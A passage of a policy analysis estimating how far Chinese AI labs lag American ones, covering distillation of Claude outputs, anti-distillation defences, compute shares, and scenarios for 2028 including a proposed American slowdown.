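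Access to data also differs among Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories use distillation as a shortcut because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can get data from the group's other businesses. It cited as evidence that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies. But in September 2026, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, compared with about 16 million for all the Chinese laboratories it had named in February. Owning a large online business evidently doesn't remove the incentive to distill, perhaps because shopping and search data contain few examples of a model completing long software tasks.

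By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any models but ByteDance's own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese press report in which Zhang argues that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but is unlikely to lead to overtaking it. The formula partly supports this, since a follower that learns only from the leader's released models can reduce its lag but can't make it negative. But Epoch AI points out that a laboratory close to the frontier needs a smaller breakthrough of its own to get past it.

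### The case against a large effect

Lambert gives distillation a more modest role in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, where he writes that most of it is benign. Labs use a strong model to clean and refine data they already have, spending many tokens to produce a few good ones. Many models can do this, though one is usually best. If that describes most of the traffic, a lab that loses access to Claude loses only the difference between Claude and the next best model it can use. Lambert also looked at what the three labs in Anthropic's first disclosure had used Claude for, and judged the impact "very mixed".

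He writes that data from a stronger model can produce very large gains in a particular area and help a laboratory catch up much faster. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that the 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have obtained could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. But he objects to inferring a large effect on general capability from large volumes of copied text, and IFP's estimate depends on that inference.

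The volume of data alone is a poor measure of the gain from distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of what MiniMax may have had, are enough to distil R1's reasoning into a smaller model. If most of the benefit comes from the first few billion tokens, the hundreds of millions of exchanges in Anthropic's reports are weak evidence of how many months China has gained.

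Those who see a large effect from distillation often point to the steadiness of the lag. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, which campaigns for tougher policy on China, argues that a consistent delay of a few months is better explained by a cycle of copying American models and then releasing Chinese ones than by independent innovation. Epoch AI has a simpler explanation, that the compute gap has probably not changed much either. With or without distillation, the formula produces a constant lag whenever R and G are constant. The lag would be nearly constant even if R had doubled, because at a G of 13 that adds only about three months, which is less than the measured lag has varied. The steadiness is therefore not evidence for either explanation.

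### The defences of autumn 2026

Separating these explanations requires the amount of distillation to change while the number of chips stays the same. Two American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, came close to providing such a test in the autumn of 2026, when they strengthened their defences against distillation. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI reports that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. The measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

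The companies reported these numbers, which describe the defences and not their effect on Chinese models. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion of its 100 billion tokens, more than twice what the R1 distillation needed. A 99% cut would have left it with 1 billion, which is too few. So whether the defences matter could depend on where in Anthropic's range the true figure falls. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk thinks that hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical ability better than its coding ability, because a laboratory can check a program by running it and continue the training itself.

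Each view leads to a different prediction if the defences hold. The months below assume that G is 13 and that distillation stops completely.

| View | Expected increase in the lag | Where it should appear first |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, distillation worth 4× the compute | 6.5 months | agentic coding and other skills learned by practice |
| Epoch AI, several-fold but less than 10× | about 5 to 10 months | the same skills |
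| Lambert, mostly data processing | small | a few targeted skills |
| A steady compute gap explains the lag | none, unless access to chips changes | nowhere in particular |

Agentic coding belongs in the first two rows because the copying concentrated on it. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax's campaign focused on this skill and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks.

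A backward-looking lag grows by at most a day per day, so the increase must be gradual. If the lag was six and a half months in mid-October, it could not reach nine months before about the end of the year, or IFP's full 13 months before the end of April 2027. The actual increase should be slower, because Chinese laboratories keep the data they have already collected. Tom's Hardware published its nine-month estimate by late November, so that number can only be a forecast. The outlet's report that DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning is early support for the view that distillation matters, but it concerns one company and relies on another outlet's reporting.

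The supply of chips changed at almost the same time, which complicates the test. The American rule on renting took effect in November, with a grace period for existing providers until mid-February 2027. In the previous section's projection, losing all rented capacity raises the national compute ratio from 15 to 22. At a G of 13, that adds a little under two months to the lag, or almost four if the rented capacity would otherwise have grown with the world's stock. A lag of nine or ten months in the summer of 2027 could therefore reflect a modest effect from distillation, the loss of rented chips, or both.

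Comparing companies could help show whether they are falling behind because of the new defences against distillation or the rule on renting chips. ByteDance trains its latest models on rented chips in Southeast Asia and has forbidden the distillation of other companies' models. If its staff obey the ban, the defences should hardly affect ByteDance, while the rental rule should hurt it more than most. Anthropic says MiniMax and Alibaba relied heavily on Claude's outputs. If they fall further behind over the winter while ByteDance keeps pace with the frontier, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause. If ByteDance falls behind just as fast as they do once the grace period ends, the loss of rented chips is more likely. Alibaba also trains in Southeast Asia, so the comparison is most informative before mid-February, while existing rental contracts can still run.

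## Scenarios for who leads by 2028 and what happens if the leader slows down

A scenario describes one possible course of events and the assumptions behind it. Unlike a trend line, it can include decisions no government has yet taken, such as pooling a country's chips in one project or slowing AI development. The best-known scenario for frontier AI is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over much of AI research in 2027 and 2028. China steals American methods and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028.

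### The share of compute that one project controls

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. In a reply from the spring of 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. But a five-to-one lead between countries can be much larger or smaller between their leading projects. The difference depends on compute concentration, the share of a country's AI compute that its largest single project controls:

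project's share of world compute = country's share × concentration

| Project | Country's share | Concentration | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Chinese national project, forecast for 2027 | 15% | 67% | 10% |
| Google, 2025 | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Leading American company, forecast for 2026 and 2027 | 75% | 20 to 27% | 15 to 20% |

In the forecast, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027, while American companies stay separate. The compute ratio between the leading projects is then 1.5 to 2. If effective compute grows 13× a year, the rate used in the previous section, that ratio gives a lag of two to three months. A lag of three to six months would require either slower growth, about 4× to 5× a year, or an American advantage in methods.

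Pooling alone can't put China ahead under these assumptions. A single project with every Chinese chip would have 15% of world compute, which only equals the low end of the range for the American leader. If the US has 10 times as much compute as China, as Fist and colleagues estimate, China can't match any American company with more than a tenth of US compute.

The Washington think tank CSIS is less confident that the compute gap protects the American lead. Its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips for one competitive laboratory, not how many chips each country has in total. CSIS thinks China has enough to match training runs on 100,000 chips, and possibly runs on 300,000 to 500,000. But if current trends continue, it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and at that scale national totals would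 matter again.

AI Futures Project also estimated that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls, and that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If American companies pay the lower price, they add 6.4 units of compute for every unit that China adds. That is more than the existing ratio of 5 to 1, so the gap should slowly widen, although the group concluded that it would stay the same.

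### How the forecast has done so far

The forecast of the lag was roughly right. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months is just above the forecast range, and Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (2026) puts the usual lag at around six months.

China still had not pooled its chips in late 2026. Rival companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had separate stockpiles, and the start-ups had much smaller supplies. By the group's figures, DeepSeek had a fifteenth of Google's compute, which would put it almost 13 months behind at the same growth rate. Chinese labs stayed closer than that without a national project, so distillation and other help from American work probably explain more of the short lag than the forecast implied.

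Pooling would still make a large difference. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's total for China at the end of 2025 is 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI used. Without the chips rented abroad, two thirds is 1.2 million. Scarcity may also cause some concentration. Mint reports that the large companies get priority for the best domestic chips, while the start-ups make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money.

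The forecast also assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its controls poorly. The November 2026 rule on renting chips is a step toward better enforcement, which the group expected to widen the American lead. But the group expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI does not take over AI research until then.

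### When AI speeds up AI research

In the AI Futures Project's model of automated research, AI systems increase the number of researchers a thousandfold, and each one is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because testing ideas still requires chips. The group concludes that if China had two to four times as much human talent, it would make almost no difference.

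That claim is too strong. If research speed is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, these figures imply an exponent of 0.47, and a country with four times the researchers would progress 1.9 times as fast. The exponent is lower if part of the 25× comes from the quality of the AI researchers, but the effect of having more researchers is unlikely to be negligible. The group's better argument is that methods leak between laboratories too easily for either country to keep a large advantage in them.

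Automated research can widen or shrink a lead, depending on whose AI the follower uses and how much compute the follower has. In the first section's example, the leader is at 150 points and the follower, six months behind, is at 142. If automated research lets the leader gain 12 points in the next six months and 18 in the six months after that, the leader reaches 180 after a year.

| What the follower has | Follower's score after a year | Gap | Backward-looking lag |
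|---|---|---|---|
| Its own AI, as much compute as the leader | 162 | 18 points | 6 months |
| Its own AI, less compute | 151 | 29 points | 12 months |
| The leader's AI, as much compute | 172 | 8 points | under 3 months |
| The leader's AI, less compute | 158 | 22 points | 8 months |

In the first row, the follower takes the same path as the leader, six months behind. The lag stays constant, but the capability gap between the two countries' models more than doubles because capability grows more in each six-month period than in the one before.

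*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The rows with less compute use this estimate. As a simplification, the example applies the 1.9 to all progress, including progress from larger training runs.

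In the last two rows, the follower does its research with the leader's AI, for instance by paying for access. With equal compute, both then gain the same number of points, and the lag shrinks because the leader covers eight points in less and less time. This is realistic, since Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models as research tools. If an American laboratory keeps its best research model to itself, the follower moves from the fourth row to the second.

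It isn't clear yet how strong this feedback is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Cunningham and colleagues, as described earlier, estimated that AI's contribution to research was still too small for progress to accelerate by itself. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year can't be used to tell which view is right, because a two-year average would hide a change that began that summer.

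### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two scenarios in which the size of the American lead depends on American policy. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

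Anthropic introduces the paper's second scenario as one in which Chinese companies catch up with America and even overtake it, but in the scenario itself they remain a few months behind. That is roughly the lag analysts measure today, so the paper compares the present gap with a much larger one.

The argument's premise is that compute matters more than any other input. Anthropic writes that most past gains in capability came from using more compute, and that talent, data and good methods are useless without enough of it. Executives at Chinese laboratories also say chips are their main constraint. An executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These statements are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show how many months of delay it causes.

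Anthropic also assumes that China can't soon make enough chips of its own. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is the best-supported premise for the period to 2028, because the memory shortage described earlier is further evidence for it.

Another premise is Anthropic's claim, mentioned earlier, that loopholes and distillation have kept Chinese laboratories close. Analysts disagree about how much distillation contributes.

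The last premise is that a compute lead grows by itself. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI systems will run more and more of the experiments. This premise (the second row of the table above) has the least evidence, and it holds only if the leader can keep its discoveries from spreading.

Anthropic doesn't show how it got a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times China's compute if the controls tighten. If effective compute grows 13× a year and there is no distillation, that ratio gives a lag of 11 months, just short of the range. A lag of 24 months would take a ratio of 169. If growth is only 5× a year, the ratio of 11 gives 18 months. A lead of about a year is therefore plausible if the measures work, but two years would require slower progress at the frontier or strong feedback from automated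 research.

Anthropic would gain from tighter rules on its Chinese competitors. The paper recommends stricter chip controls, action against distillation and government help in exporting American AI. Chhabra (2025) made a similar case for the company in earlier testimony to a Senate committee, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But Anthropic also loses customers by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies, so its position isn't purely commercial.

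*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and criticizes the company's unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence. This is partly fair. Anthropic's paper does mention the worries that controls could speed up Chinese chipmaking or force Chinese laboratories to innovate, but it dismisses each in a few sentences. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accuses Anthropic of using a real geopolitical risk to justify regulation that would protect its market position. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) says the company should have called for dialogue and cooperation.

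Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that the winner takes everything, on the grounds that models are becoming interchangeable. In the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, were Chinese in April 2026. But usage also depends on price, so it is weak evidence of capability.

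By the end of 2026 the United States had done part of what Anthropic recommended. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to a lead in compute, while the lag in capability would grow by only about two months, much as in the previous section's calculation.

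The US curbs may first delay Chinese model releases. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. But the US government will decide licence applications case by case, and ChinaTalk doubts that it will enforce the rule firmly.

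### If the United States limits its own inputs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work could keep up, which he calls "pacing". A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk concludes that limits on what American laboratories put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, would erase a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. This contradicts the usual objection to pacing, which is that China would carry on and take the lead.

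One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. With effective compute growing 13× a year, a laboratory that gives up half its compute falls back by a little over three months. It would have to give up three quarters to lose a lead of six and a half months. These figures assume a single cut, after which the laboratory's compute grows as fast as before. A lasting limit on growth is more serious because the lead keeps shrinking.

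The other reason is that a follower that depends on the leader slows down too. To estimate roughly how much this can matter, suppose the United States starts with 16 times China's compute, distillation multiplies China's effective compute by four, and effective compute grows 13× a year in both countries, 5× from compute and 2.6× from methods. The United States then halves its speed, making in a year the progress it used to make in six months.

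| What happens in China | Time until China overtakes |
|---|---|
| It keeps its pace and the full benefit of distillation | 13 months |
| It keeps its pace, but distillation stops helping as the gap closes | 26 months |
| The same, and new methods also arrive at half the speed | 41 months |

In the first row, China has to close only a fourfold gap, because distillation closes the rest. But a laboratory can't learn much from a model no better than its own. To pass the United States, China would have to close the whole 16-fold gap with its own chips and methods, which takes twice as long. The third row adds the assumption that Chinese laboratories take their new methods from American ones, so methods improve more slowly in both countries. In all three rows, Chinese compute grows 5× a year, which is generous given the shortage of chips.

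The essay *America First* makes the same argument without numbers. If Chinese laboratories rely on frontier models for their progress, their keeping up doesn't imply that they could take the lead when public American models improve more slowly.

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, proposes that American laboratories use some of their compute advantage for safety and security. An American laboratory could match a Chinese one's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese one and still have chips left over. To set a limit on research compute this way, the United States would need a good estimate of how much compute Chinese laboratories use for research. Parrack also suggests that such a limit might not slow research much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed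 OpenAI by weeks to months.

Many safety rules would affect the lead far less than a limit on research would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers proposals to make developers publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and calls them relatively cheap. If such duties took 1% of a laboratory's compute, the lead would shrink by about a day and a half according to the formula.

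### If laboratories hold finished models back

American laboratories could also keep developing models at full speed but release them later, after more safety testing. ChinaTalk treats this scenario separately because capabilities would grow just as fast. The delay would give Chinese laboratories fewer new models to learn from.

Suppose an American laboratory releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese laboratory matches it seven months after the release. The true lag is nine months. Now suppose American laboratories start holding each model for six months longer before release.

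| How far Chinese progress depends on released American models | Lag in public scores | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely | 7 months | 15 months |
| By half | 4 months | 12 months |
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |

The true lag doesn't shrink in any row, even where Chinese models nearly catch up in public tests. American laboratories can also use their withheld models for their own research, which could increase the lag further.

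The risks of slowing down are theft and lost revenue. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can steal the finished models, and doubts that laboratories could withstand a determined state without government help. Releasing models later would also reduce the revenue that pays for chips. ChinaTalk accepts that American laboratories would lose revenue but doesn't expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors.

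### The view that China would keep its pace

In an interview with ChinaTalk before his September essay, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". The essay limits pacing for the same reason, saying in a passage Qian quotes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

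*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The objection is hardest to answer if automated research becomes powerful. Suppose the leader in the earlier example stops at 150 points. A follower with less compute, using its own AI, reaches 150 after about 11 months and keeps accelerating. The leader could then resume its research and would still have more chips, but it would no longer have a lead that allowed another pause. Progress in China may also depend less on American models than the slowdown calculations assume. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

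A long slowdown would also give China more time to pool its chips, an objection that Parrack takes up.

China's other strengths would help it less, according to Qian. Most Chinese researchers at American institutions stay there, and DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories also train largely on the same internet text as American ones. Qian doesn't think talent or power could change who leads during a slowdown.

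The case for China overtaking therefore depends mainly on chips and on how well Chinese laboratories perform without American models. Both may become clearer in 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that it will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### Forecasts by judgement

Some forecasters give a probability or a date without a formal model. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones in the next three to five years at 20% or less. Speakers in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* were similarly cautious because American companies have far more compute and capital, which let them pursue several lines of research at once, and because some of that work may never become public.

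State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* makes a bolder prediction, that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The prediction counts as correct only if the laboratory's model comes first on a broad ranking, such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index, and stays there through routine updates. State of AI planned to grade it in October 2026. In late November it looked far from coming true, given the 18-point American lead on the Artificial Analysis index reported by Tom's Hardware. The prediction is easier to meet than the one Lin had in mind, because a well-timed release can top one leaderboard without putting its country ahead overall.

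The other forecasts are about when China will match a particular American model. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports the reply as a forecast that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. Both dates are close to those from scaling01's trend lines, described earlier. Tang made his forecast before the United States restricted rented chips and before his own company's next model fell behind schedule.
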